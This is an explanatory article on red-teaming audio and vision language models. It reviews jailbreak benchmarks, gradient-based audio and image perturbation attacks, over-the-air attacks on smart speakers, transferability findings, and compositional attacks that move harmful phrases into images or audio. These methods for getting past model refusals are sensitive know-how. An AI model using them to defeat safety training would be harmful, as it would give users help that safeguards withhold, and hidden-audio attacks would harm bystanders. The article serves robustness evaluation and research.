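# Red-teaming audio and vision language models: perturbation attacks, compositional attacks and how to benchmark robustness to both

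## How models that hear and see are tested by attack

An audio language model is a large language model that takes sound as input, through an audio encoder, and answers in text or speech. Voice assistants are the most familiar use, but these models can also transcribe meetings or describe what is happening in a recording, and many recent ones also accept images and video. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Researchers test that training by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find where its safeguards fail. Red-teaming of language models began with typed text. Sound and images give an attacker more options, because the same words can be spoken in any voice, at any speed and over any background sound, or split between a recording and a caption.

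### From a waveform to a language model's input

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits typed text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. A digital recording is a long series of amplitudes, often 16,000 a second, with no ready-made pieces like words, so a component has to convert it into vectors the language model can use.

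A cascaded system transcribes speech and passes the transcript to an ordinary text model, losing tone, accent and background noise. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separates such systems from models that take in audio directly, because it is hard to tell whether a cascade's failure comes from the transcriber or the language model.

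Models that take in audio directly come in two designs. The first uses continuous features. Qwen3.5-Omni, a current model described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), first converts the recording into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder trained on 40 million hours of audio paired with text then compresses the columns into roughly six vectors per second, each covering about 160 milliseconds. In models of this kind, a small network called the projector or adapter gives those vectors the same length as the text vectors, and the language model processes both as one sequence.

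The second design uses discrete audio tokens. It also starts from an encoder's vectors, but it replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and these entries are added to the language model's vocabulary much like new words. In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built both designs on the same encoders to compare what each keeps. Their list had 2,000 entries. They calculate that a second of speech takes 819,200 bits as continuous features and 650 as tokens, although much of the larger figure is numerical redundancy. With one encoder and an 8-billion-parameter language model, the system identified a speaker's emotion correctly 66% of the time from continuous features and 36% from tokens. Tokens gave better results for identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that combines the designs,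 receiving continuous features and discrete tokens as separate streams. Aloufi and colleagues note that the choice of design affects whether an attacker tampers with the waveform or the token sequence.

Images enter in much the same way. A vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and the model places them in the same sequence as the vectors for text and sound. Qwen3.5-Omni handles video as a series of sampled frames that go through the same encoder, with time stamps to keep them aligned with the soundtrack.

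### Refusals, and how researchers count their failures

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, including harmful text. In safety training, which comes afterwards, developers show the model harmful requests paired with the refusals they want, or have people or other models rate its answers. They adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until refusals become likely. These refusals can be quite stereotyped. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) examined 300 refusals by the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni and found that all of them began with "I'm".

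A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Somebody has to decide whether it worked, and that somebody, a person or more often another language model, is the judge. The attack success rate is then the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds that the attack worked. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, write it as

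$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, o_i)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attacker's version of the $i$-th request, $o_i$ is the model's response, and $E$ is 1 if the judge finds the response unsafe and 0 if not. If a tester tries 246 harmful requests and the judge finds 18 unsafe responses, the attack success rate is 18/246, or 7.3%.

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so Feng and colleagues also count refusals of harmless requests. Ten openly available models with no added defence refused 17.1% of those. The attack success rate also depends on the judge and the number of tries per request.

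### The same request, typed and spoken

A baseline for attacks on audio models is how often a harmful request succeeds when it is simply spoken aloud. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, gave 12 models 246 harmful requests from existing text benchmarks, first as text and then as synthetic speech in a neutral voice with an American accent. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (safest) to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. They compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of human annotators on 180 responses, including responses to attacks, and found three disagreements. Averaged over the models, the requests succeeded 17.0% of the time as text and 21.5% as speech.

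That looks like a modest general weakness to speech. The figures for single models tell against this reading.

| Model | Typed requests | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 17.0% | 21.5% |

Almost all of the difference in the averages comes from LLaMA-Omni. The other eleven models average 17.7% for text and 18.1% for speech. VITA-1.0 and Spirit LM moved by the same amount in opposite directions, so they cancel out. Peng and colleagues attribute Spirit LM's better result on speech to its poor performance with audio in general, which is not a safety feature. Qwen2-Audio's rates of 6.9% and 7.3% differ by a single request out of 246.

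LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both use continuous features from the same encoder, Whisper-large-v3, so the choice between features and tokens can't explain why one model stopped refusing harmful requests when they were spoken and the other kept refusing. Peng and colleagues plotted the vectors in each model's last layer. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when typed but a single group when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, they stayed separate even when spoken. The most likely explanation is a difference in how closely training tied the audio to the text, though a two-dimensional plot of a few models is suggestive at best.

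The paper also recommends discrete tokens as the safer design, but the evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one model with two conflicting speech results. That model, the token-based GLM-4-Voice, is listed at 18.7% for text and 19.5% for speech, but elsewhere the paper gives its speech result as 26.4%. If 26.4% is correct, the text and speech results no longer nearly match, and the average for speech rises to 22.1%.

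Six of the 12 models need some audio with every input, so Peng and colleagues added a second of silence to the typed prompts. A smaller concern is that this silence may have affected the typed results. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) found in *RedVox* that harmful or borderline responses from open models were broadly more common when text came with non-speech audio, including silence, than with text alone, and most common with speech.

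The models in JALMBench are also getting old; one dates from 2023. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 plain harmful requests to five mostly newer models and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.04 for text and 0.05 for speech. The share of answers without a stock refusal phrase rose from 10% for text to 26% for speech, so speech made the models less likely to refuse, though their answers were still seldom harmful. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time across the ten open models.

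### Why refusals carry over only in part

Developers usually build an audio language model by attaching an encoder to a text model that has already had safety training. The later training mostly teaches the model to understand audio. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) argue that this leaves the refusal of spoken requests fragile, because the model inherits it from text and nobody reinforces it with audio-specific safety data. They tested this by training three models a little further on harmless spoken questions and answers. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate of compliance with harmful spoken requests rose from 4.6% to 87.1% after training on the harmless examples whose wording was closest to harmful requests. With the same number of randomly chosen examples, the rate was 5.4%. The encoder stayed fixed throughout, so the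 damage must have been in the language model.

How much carries over should depend on how similar a spoken request and a typed one look by the time they reach the model's later layers. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ and $P_{\text{audio}}$ be the distributions of internal vectors that typed and spoken versions of the same requests produce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If

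$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{audio}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}) < \delta$$

then the probability of any given kind of output, a refusal for instance, differs between speech and text by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. With $\delta = 0.02$ the two probabilities can differ by no more than 0.1. With $\delta = 2$ they can differ by 1, which is to say by anything at all.

The bound applies to weaknesses as well as refusals, hence the "curse" in the title. Chen and colleagues took requests reworded to sound persuasive, a known text jailbreak, and had a speech synthesiser read them out. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they estimated a divergence of 0.02, and the average harmfulness score fell only from 0.84 for typed requests to 0.75 for spoken ones. On InteractiveOmni, the estimated divergence was 3.40, too large for the bound to guarantee anything, and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.35. So a model that processes speech almost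 exactly as it processes text keeps both its refusals and its vulnerability to text jailbreaks when requests are spoken, while a model that processes speech differently may lose either.

Foo and Lee looked for the part of the model that refusal depends on. They computed the average difference between the internal vectors for harmful and harmless spoken requests and treated it as a direction. They then removed that direction at one place at a time and measured how strongly the first word of the answer still leaned towards refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing it halfway through the language model cut their refusal score by 7.10, more than the average score of 6.85. Removing the equivalent direction at the projector, where the audio comes in, changed the score by 0.013. A direction computed from typed requests alone had 99% of the effect on spoken ones, which is good evidence that this model refuses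 speech largely through mechanisms carried over from text.

Foo and Lee's results are less reliable as a measure of the effect's size. The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones didn't, and when Foo and Lee used naturally worded harmless requests, the effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. All the speech was synthetic. A shift in the first word also doesn't always change the answer. The removal turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's. Foo and Lee had meant to include LLaMA-Omni but dropped it because it refused almost nothing to begin with, which fits the 58.9% in JALMBench.

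### Two families of attack

Beyond reading a request aloud, an attacker's options depend first on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients to find how to change each input value to make a chosen output more likely. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the responses. Anyone can download Qwen2-Audio and attack it with white-box access, but outsiders have only black-box access to GPT-4o's audio model.

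Feng and colleagues sort the published audio attacks by whether they change the words, the manner of speaking, the waveform, or the model's internal vectors. Perturbation attacks and compositional attacks differ greatly under almost any such classification. A perturbation attack uses numerical search to find a change to the sound or image that pushes the model towards a chosen output. A compositional attack combines ordinary, perceptible parts, such as several voices, a background sound or a picture, so that the harmful meaning lies in the combination or in a part the safeguards overlook.

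Perturbation attacks usually depend on a particular model's weights and may change the audio in a way no listener would notice. Compositional attacks need no access to the weights, and everything in them is plainly audible. A model could hold up well against one and badly against the other. Researchers report both as attack success rates, which invites comparison, but it is unclear whether one number or one test set can describe a model's robustness to both.

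## Perturbation attacks: changing the signal by optimisation

In a perturbation attack, an algorithm searches numerically for a change to the signal that makes the attacker's chosen response more likely. This search defines the attack, so the change can be faint or as obvious as a burst of noise.

### The objective

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, set out the usual form of the problem for audio. Leaving aside a penalty on the perturbation's total energy, it is

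$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\left(r_i \mid x+\delta,\ t,\ r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The original recording $x$ is a list of amplitudes, and the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length. The attacker does not change any accompanying text, $t$. The target response consists of the tokens $r_1$ to $r_m$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to each token after producing the previous ones. The attacker minimises the loss, which is zero if the model is certain to give the target and grows as the target becomes less likely. The condition on the right prevents any amplitude from changing by more than $\epsilon$. Amplitudes usually run from −1 to 1, so $\epsilon = 0.01$ lets each one change by up to 1% of the maximum.

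Most attacks aim for an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" rather than a whole harmful answer, and rely on the model to continue. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, according to research that Fang and colleagues cite, and the stereotyped refusals that Foo and Lee found are consistent with this. But a model that starts agreeably may still not comply. When Fang and colleagues let the search stop at an average probability of about 0.7 per target token instead of 0.9, 92% of Qwen3-Omni's responses still avoided a stock refusal, but the share that a judge found compliant fell from 87% to 32%.

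A five-second recording has about 80,000 amplitudes to adjust. For each one, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that amplitude changed slightly. The attacker moves them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any that have passed the limit, and repeats, often hundreds of times. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, because it means working backwards from the loss through every layer. An attacker without the weights could in principle estimate the gradient by changing one amplitude at a time and watching the output, but a single step would take about 80,000 queries. There are also cruder searches that use no gradient.

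### Origins in image and speech recognition

Researchers described such perturbations in image classifiers in 2013. Those attacks had the opposite objective, which was to raise the loss on the correct label until the classifier chose a different one. Attacks on speech recognisers came next. According to Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) in *I am bad*, the early ones only made transcriptions worse, but in 2018 Carlini and Wagner showed that they could alter a recording to produce a transcription of their choice. Later work made the changes harder to hear and more likely to work despite poor sound quality.

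An attack on a language model can aim for more than a wrong label, such as getting the model to comply with a harmful request. Images are easier to optimise for this than typed text, because pixel values can change by small amounts and words can't. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues and Qi and colleagues used gradients to make images that jailbroke vision-language models. Qi and colleagues found that a single image could make a model comply with many harmful requests, including kinds not used in the optimisation. A perturbation that works across requests is called universal.

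### Discrete tokens and limits on audibility

Waveforms are continuous too, but in models that use discrete audio tokens, a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the tokens the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the sound. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) works around this by building attacks on models with continuous features and testing them on token-based ones. AdvWave, an earlier attack, first optimises the token representations and then searches for a waveform that matches them.

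An attacker may also need to hide the perturbation from listeners. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins tried three ways of doing this: capping the change to each amplitude, filtering the perturbation out of chosen frequencies, and placing a short burst of sound before an untouched recording. They ran 178 optimisations on one model, SALMONN-7B, using a handful of recordings, including music and a child asking about the highest mountain. The target outputs were 66 derogatory sentences. They tested the resulting audio with typed harmful prompts that the model had declined without it.

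The best perturbation succeeded on 65% of prompts of the kind it was built for, and an inaudible one reached 55%. The researchers could no longer hear the added noise once the cap was 0.001 or lower. Average success rates were lower, at 17.7% with a cap, 14% with a filter and 15.4% with a burst in front of the recording. Unoptimised random noise succeeded 8% of the time. Tighter limits did not lower the success rate, and with two of the three methods the strictest setting produced the most effective attack. This unexpected result suggests that success depends heavily on the recording and on luck in the search.

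A one-second burst optimised on four recordings at once worked on an average of 28.3% of prompts when placed before a fifth recording. A burst optimised on all five worked on 40% when played alone. The model still answered simple reasoning questions almost as well as before, so the perturbations had not merely broken it.

When no limit on audibility applied, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the altered music as a first-person declaration of bigotry, which gave the paper its title. A human listener heard only noise. The sound labels from another part of SALMONN also shifted towards "speech". Hidden speech is evidently not the only way such an attack can work, because quieter perturbations left the transcriptions unchanged and still succeeded on 7% to 40% of prompts. The judge also scored toxicity, so these figures mostly measure hateful language and are weak evidence of whether the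 model would give usable instructions for something dangerous.

### Attackers who cannot choose the request

Chen, Song and colleagues criticise earlier audio attacks because all seven they review assume that the attacker controls the entire prompt. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is the user, trying to get forbidden help, but less so when the user is the victim, for example if somebody hides a loudspeaker near a smart speaker in a kitchen. They call this second attacker the weak adversary. A weak adversary can add a sound only after the user has finished talking, and doesn't know in advance what the user will say or for how long.

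The perturbation then has to work after many different requests, and it has to survive the trip through the air. Walls and furniture return delayed, muffled copies of a sound, which blur it before it reaches the microphone. A room impulse response describes this effect for a given room and position, and by combining it mathematically with a clean recording, researchers can simulate how the recording would sound there. AudioJailbreak averages the loss over both sources of variation:

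$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(u_k \,\|\, (s+\delta)*h_j,\ r\big)$$

Here $u_k$ is one of $K$ sample user requests, $s$ is the sound that carries the perturbation, $h_j$ is one of $M$ simulated rooms, and $r$ is the target response. The symbol $\|$ means "followed by", and $*$ applies the room's echoes. When the search used only one request instead of averaging over $K$ of them, success on unseen requests fell to nearly zero.

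The success rates in the strong and weak settings aren't comparable because they measure different things. In the strong setting, where the attacker had full control, an attack had to produce an answer that a judge found harmful. At least 46% of harmful requests succeeded within ten tries on each of eight continuous-feature models. The rate was nearly 100% in the weak setting, but there an attack only had to make the model begin its reply with a fixed, rude phrase declining to answer. That is denial of service, which is a nuisance for the user but doesn't provide harmful help.

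The same caution applies to the paper's results against OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. The strong attack never succeeded, while the weak one produced the rude phrase in 13% to 34% of requests within ten tries. In that test, the carrying sound was itself a spoken instruction to say the phrase, with the perturbation added to it. On the models under attack, some carrying sounds worked without any perturbation, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributed.

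Chen, Song and colleagues ran the loudspeaker tests with a smart speaker and a phone in a large room, with an air conditioner running and traffic outside. On Qwen-Audio, the strong attack succeeded on 88% of requests within ten tries from two metres away. The weak attack reached 100% with the user's voice and the attacker's speaker on opposite sides of the phone, and 70% with both on the same side. Perturbations made without simulated echoes had a 0% success rate in the weak setting, even with no limit on their size.

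Averaged over the eight models, the success rate for a single playing of the weak attack fell from 78% at one metre to 60% at two and 37% at three. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, who did not optimise for echoes, found that playing and re-recording the sound weakened their attack more than any other degradation they tried, though many of their perturbations kept some effect.

In this study, the added sound is clearly audible, and stealth instead means hiding its purpose by using birdsong, music, harmless speech or speech too fast to follow. Thirty listeners judged three clips of each kind. They heard a harmful instruction in 83% of the undisguised attacks, but no instruction in 90% of those built on sound effects or music. A limit on the size of $\delta$ does not measure this kind of concealment.

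### Where in the recording the attack acts

Most attacks adjust the whole waveform at every step. Fang and colleagues asked whether this is necessary. They divided each recording into stretches that each correspond to one of the encoder's vectors, which they call audio tokens even though these models use continuous features. On Qwen3-Omni, 16% of the stretches accounted for 90% of the gradient's energy. At each step, their method therefore selects the stretches where the gradient is strongest and sets it to zero elsewhere.

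They tested it on 50 harmful requests, each in two synthetic voices. They compared it with SpeechGuard, an earlier attack that adjusts the whole waveform, and a version of AdvWave that adds an optimised sound after the request. The table gives the share of responses that a judge found compliant.

| Attack | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain spoken request) | 0% | 1% | 49% |
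| SpeechGuard | 42% | 49% | 34% |
| AdvWave | 45% | 4% | 68% |
| Fang and colleagues, all stretches | 87% | 65% | 71% |
| Fang and colleagues, a quarter at each step | 86% | 53% | 72% |
| Full search, then cut to a quarter | 1% | 6% | 51% |

Restricting the updates to a quarter of the stretches barely lowered the success rate on two models and lowered it by 12 points on the third. On Qwen3-Omni it took about 26% more steps, and updating only a tenth of the stretches still gave a 67% success rate. These results support the claim that the search needs only part of the gradient at any one time. The attack is not confined to a few moments of the recording, because cutting a finished perturbation down to its most important quarter made the success rate collapse (last row of the table). The method chooses the stretches again at every step, so the final perturbation can cover far more than a quarter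 of the recording.

On LLaMA-Omni, SpeechGuard did worse than reading the request aloud. None of the model's responses to the attack contained a stock refusal, so the perturbation presumably spoiled the answers in some other way.

*GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) scores each frequency band by how much it helps the attack relative to how much it matters for transcription, then confines one universal perturbation, the same for every input, to the best-scoring bands. The attack succeeded on an average of 88.46% of requests across four models and damaged ordinary transcription less than earlier attacks did. Using every band did not give the strongest attack. The attacker has to change the spectrogram that the model computes internally, which requires extensive access to the system.

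In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested claims about the location of audio jailbreaks with unusually careful controls. They ran AdvWave-P, a variant that adds a perturbation to the whole recording, on Qwen2-Audio with 520 harmful requests and a perturbation cap of 0.01. The attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 76.7%. After comparing the judge with a human annotator, they estimated that the true rate under attack was nearer 87%.

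They then divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time. Without the top band, the success rate fell to 5.4%. This is weak evidence that the jailbreak depends specifically on high frequencies, because the effect of removing a band closely tracked how much of the perturbation's energy it contained (rank correlation 0.95). When they redrew the boundaries so that each band held the same energy, removing any one of them brought the rate down to between 7% and 16%. Removing the same energy from scattered points reduced the rate less than removing a continuous band, particularly at low frequencies. So the result depends on where the band boundaries are set and whether the removed part is continuous or scattered. The effect of one narrow band near the top of the range remains unexplained because it had no matched control.

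The attack can also succeed with many different sets of frequency components. In a pilot with 20 requests, Chen, Kim and colleagues repeated the search with the perturbation confined to random selections of about half the components, and the success rate averaged 86%. GRM's selection rule gave 75%, at the bottom of the range for random selections. This is a reason not to treat the bands GRM chooses as special, though it doesn't refute GRM, whose rule also aims to protect transcription.

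Their results on network depth are also tentative. After adjusting for energy, they found that the bands whose removal most changed the model's internal vectors were also those whose removal was most likely to break the attack. This association grew stronger from the projector to layer 30 of the language model's 32. To test for causation, they took internal vectors from a run with the full attack and inserted them, one layer at a time, into a run with part of the perturbation missing. This restored the jailbreak only when the vectors were inserted near the language model's input. By the later layers, other positions in the sequence have already processed the incomplete audio, so the test can't rule out an effect that builds up gradually. The test also used only 12 requests. Foo and Lee identified a place in one model where removing a direction disabled refusals, but nobody has yet done the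 equivalent for an audio perturbation.

### Attacking the image encoder alone

Working backwards through an entire model takes a lot of memory and time. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, avoid most of it by ignoring the language model. They need the weights of the image encoder only, which made up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they attacked. Given an encoder $v$, a source picture $x$ and a target picture $x'$, they solve

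$$\min_{\delta}\ D\big(v(x+\delta),\ v(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $D$ is the mean squared difference between two sets of vectors. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for the altered tank as for an ambulance, the language model has little choice but to describe an ambulance. In the untargeted version, the attacker just pushes the vectors as far as possible from the original ones.

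Untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs changed the meaning of the model's one-sentence description at least 93% of the time. Targeted attacks were much harder because the source and target pictures were paired at random, so an attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Granite-Vision gave the target's description in up to 47% of cases and Phi-3.5-Vision in about 2%. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack on the encoder took about 100 seconds, while a search through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes. The largest perturbation limit let each colour value change by a fifth of its range, which is hard to call imperceptible, but the untargeted attacks needed only a quarter of that.

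The models in these experiments misdescribed pictures but were not asked for anything harmful, so the attacks were not jailbreaks. The finding matters because developers reuse encoders. Zini and colleagues note that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen's model has the same image encoder as the small one they attacked. They expect perturbations to carry over to systems that share an encoder, but they did not test this. In audio, all four models in the GRM study use the encoder from Whisper-large-v3, so a similar attack on sound would have many possible targets.

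### Transfer to other models

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can build a perturbation on a similar open model and hope that it transfers to the target. Perturbations often transfer between image classifiers, but not always. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many published attacks under the same conditions. Perturbations from a basic iterative attack fooled the classifier they were built on 99.6% of the time and seven other ordinary classifiers 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. A more elaborate method, GRA, raised that range to 46.3% to 84.6%. Some published methods failed to beat the established baselines.

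Image jailbreaks transfer far less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against, but almost none affected another model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest.

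Attacks transferred only between very similar models. When two models started from identical weights and one was then trained on some extra data, an image built on the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Further training weakened the effect. After two more passes through the same data, the attack raised the score only from 30% to about 40%. Images built on eight close relatives of a target worked almost perfectly, except when the target's training included an additional stage. Outsiders are unlikely to have access to eight close relatives of a commercial model.

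*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that text jailbreaks transfer between models and image jailbreaks don't because text attacks change data that models share, while image attacks change internal representations that differ between models. Suppose one network turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of length $H$ and outputs $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network uses the vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But if we add a perturbation $\delta$ to each network's internal vector, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the second change is as likely to help the attack as to hinder it, and its size is on average only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi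 H)}$ times that of the largest possible first change, or about 1.2% for vectors of length 4,096.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks often fail to transfer between models because an image, although it is an input, acts like a change to the model's internal representation. The language model, which determines whether the system refuses, receives the image only as vectors from an encoder and projector, in a form particular to that model. This explanation is partly a matter of how one chooses to describe the system, but it fits the evidence. Text suffixes optimised on two vision models reached success rates of up to 100% on others, though some got 0%. Image jailbreaks did transfer when the projectors' output vectors had a similar geometry, which would also explain the 2024 success with closely related models.

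*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a transferable image jailbreak, a single image designed to work across both harmful requests and models. Schaeffer and colleagues had avoided claiming that no such jailbreak exists. Their 2024 finding still holds for ordinary attacks, since the 2026 paper describes earlier optimised images as highly specific to one model.

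Evidence on whether audio attacks transfer between models is patchy. Chen, Song and colleagues tested strong attacks built on each of their eight models against the others. The success rate per try was between 11% and 20% on Mini-Omni but never exceeded 1.8% on Qwen2-Audio. They sensibly excluded requests that succeeded without an attack, but this left very few for some targets. The percentages for SALMONN are all consistent with just three requests. Chen, Kim and colleagues found no transfer in either direction between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, although the two models share an encoder. No results so far support the possibility, raised by Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, that audio jailbreaks transfer better than image ones because they sometimes contain hidden speech that other models could also recognise.

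### Use in evaluation

Perturbation attacks come closest to measuring how badly a model can fail when someone with full access tries hard, but they only give a lower bound. AdvWave succeeded on only 4% of requests against Qwen2.5-Omni, which might have led a tester to think the model robust, but a better search succeeded on 65% of the same requests. The success rate measured during a search can also be too high. When Chen, Kim and colleagues halved the size limit, their attack succeeded on 84% of 50 requests during the search but on only 32% when they ran the finished audio through the model again, for reasons they have not identified. Reported rates should come from rerunning the finished audio.

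Researchers can also use these attacks to experiment on a model's internal workings, by changing one part of a perturbation and observing how the internal vectors and the answer change. Fang and colleagues present their method as a way to study these mechanisms, not to attack models that are accessible only through an interface.

Only the developer of a closed model has the weights needed to run the search on it directly. Everyone else depends on perturbations transferring from other models, and a failed transfer is hard to interpret. From the 0% result for strong attacks on GPT-4o-Audio, outsiders can't tell whether the model and its filters resist perturbations well or whether perturbations built on eight smaller models were unlikely to work on it.

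## Compositional attacks: harmful meaning spread over ordinary parts

Compositional attacks largely avoid the transfer problem, because attackers don't have to optimise them against a model's weights. Researchers use "compositional" for two ways of combining sounds, pictures and text, and the difference affects which defences could work.

### Two senses of composition

Suppose a classifier $C$ labels any input, or any part of one, as safe or unsafe. In the first sense of composition, every part is safe and only the whole is unsafe:

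$$C(p_1)=\dots=C(p_n)=\text{safe},\qquad C(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\text{unsafe}$$

One example in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) pairs an image of two labelled products with a request to follow the instructions on the labels. The image and the request each seem harmless alone, but it is unclear whether the user means to use one product or both, and the danger depends on which. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) is an earlier benchmark of such cases, and its title is a fair definition of the first sense.

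In the second sense, at least one part is unsafe by itself, but it sits where safeguards are absent or weak. A recording might contain a harmful conversation while the typed question next to it is bland. A filter that checked every part separately could in principle catch this attack, but not the first kind, because those parts are harmful only in combination.

The line between the two senses isn't sharp, because it depends on how strict the classifier is and on where one part stops and the next begins. If an attacker cuts the name of a dangerous object out of a request and prints it in a picture, a strict classifier would flag the picture, while a lenient one would treat the name as an ordinary noun.

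### Precedents with images

For *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions that a model should not answer, spread over 13 scenarios. They replaced the key phrase in each question with a reference to an image, and made three versions of that image: a generated picture of the phrase, the phrase in print, and the two together. They tested 12 models on the resulting 5,040 text-image pairs.

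For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, the average attack success rate rose from 41.0% for the original typed questions to 71.5% with the printed phrase. The increase was larger in the eight scenarios with plainly harmful requests, where the average rose from 11% for typed questions to 16% with a generated picture and 55% with the printed phrase. In the other five scenarios, which concern politics or professional advice such as legal opinions, the model already answered 79% to 95% of the typed questions. The model often refused when the harmful phrase was typed but complied when the same phrase appeared in an image. Generated pictures were much less effective, perhaps because a picture seldom identifies exactly what the question is about.

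In a pilot with 300 harmful questions, Liu and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied only the picture. With an irrelevant picture, attacks succeeded on 5.1% of questions about illegal activity and 2.3% of those about hate speech. A relevant picture raised both rates considerably. They hypothesize that a relevant picture activates the component that connects vision to language, which developers usually train without any safety data, while an irrelevant one leaves the language model's own refusals in effect. They did not examine the model's internals to test this.

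Many later image benchmarks made things too easy by leaving the harm in the text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual leakage. With text $T$ and image $I$, an unsafe pair leaks if

$$C(T,I)=C(T)=\text{unsafe}$$

so a model can refuse correctly without looking at the image. Hu and colleagues had a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, label the pairs in four benchmarks, first with the image and then without. Between 31% and 91% of the pairs were unsafe, and in each benchmark all but one percentage point or less were unsafe on the text alone. A classifier that pays little attention to images would produce the same result, however. When GPT-4o did the labelling, the gap was between 0 and 5 points. Leakage was still the rule, but not quite as complete as the first test suggested.

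Leakage would explain why, earlier that year, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) had reported that safety training on text alone protected vision-language models about as well as training on images and text. If the benchmark text revealed the harm, a model could pass with text training alone. To test this, Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless. They generated harmful questions, had GPT-4o rewrite them until only the image conveyed the harm, and checked the results by hand. The table gives the share of safe responses on VLSBench and on SafeBench, one of the benchmarks with leakage.

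| Model and safety training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none added | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images and text | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none added | 87.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images and text | 100% | 78.4% |

The two benchmarks used different judge models, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is far too large for that to matter much. The LLaVA rows fit the leakage explanation well. The Qwen2-VL rows fit it only in part, because text-only training produced about five-sixths of the improvement that training with images did, on a benchmark whose text isn't supposed to reveal the harmful content. In at least some models, refusals learned from text can evidently extend to images.

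Without added training, GPT-4o responded safely to 21.4% of the examples in VLSBench and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%. Nearly all of Gemini's safe responses were answers with a warning attached; it refused outright 1.3% of the time.

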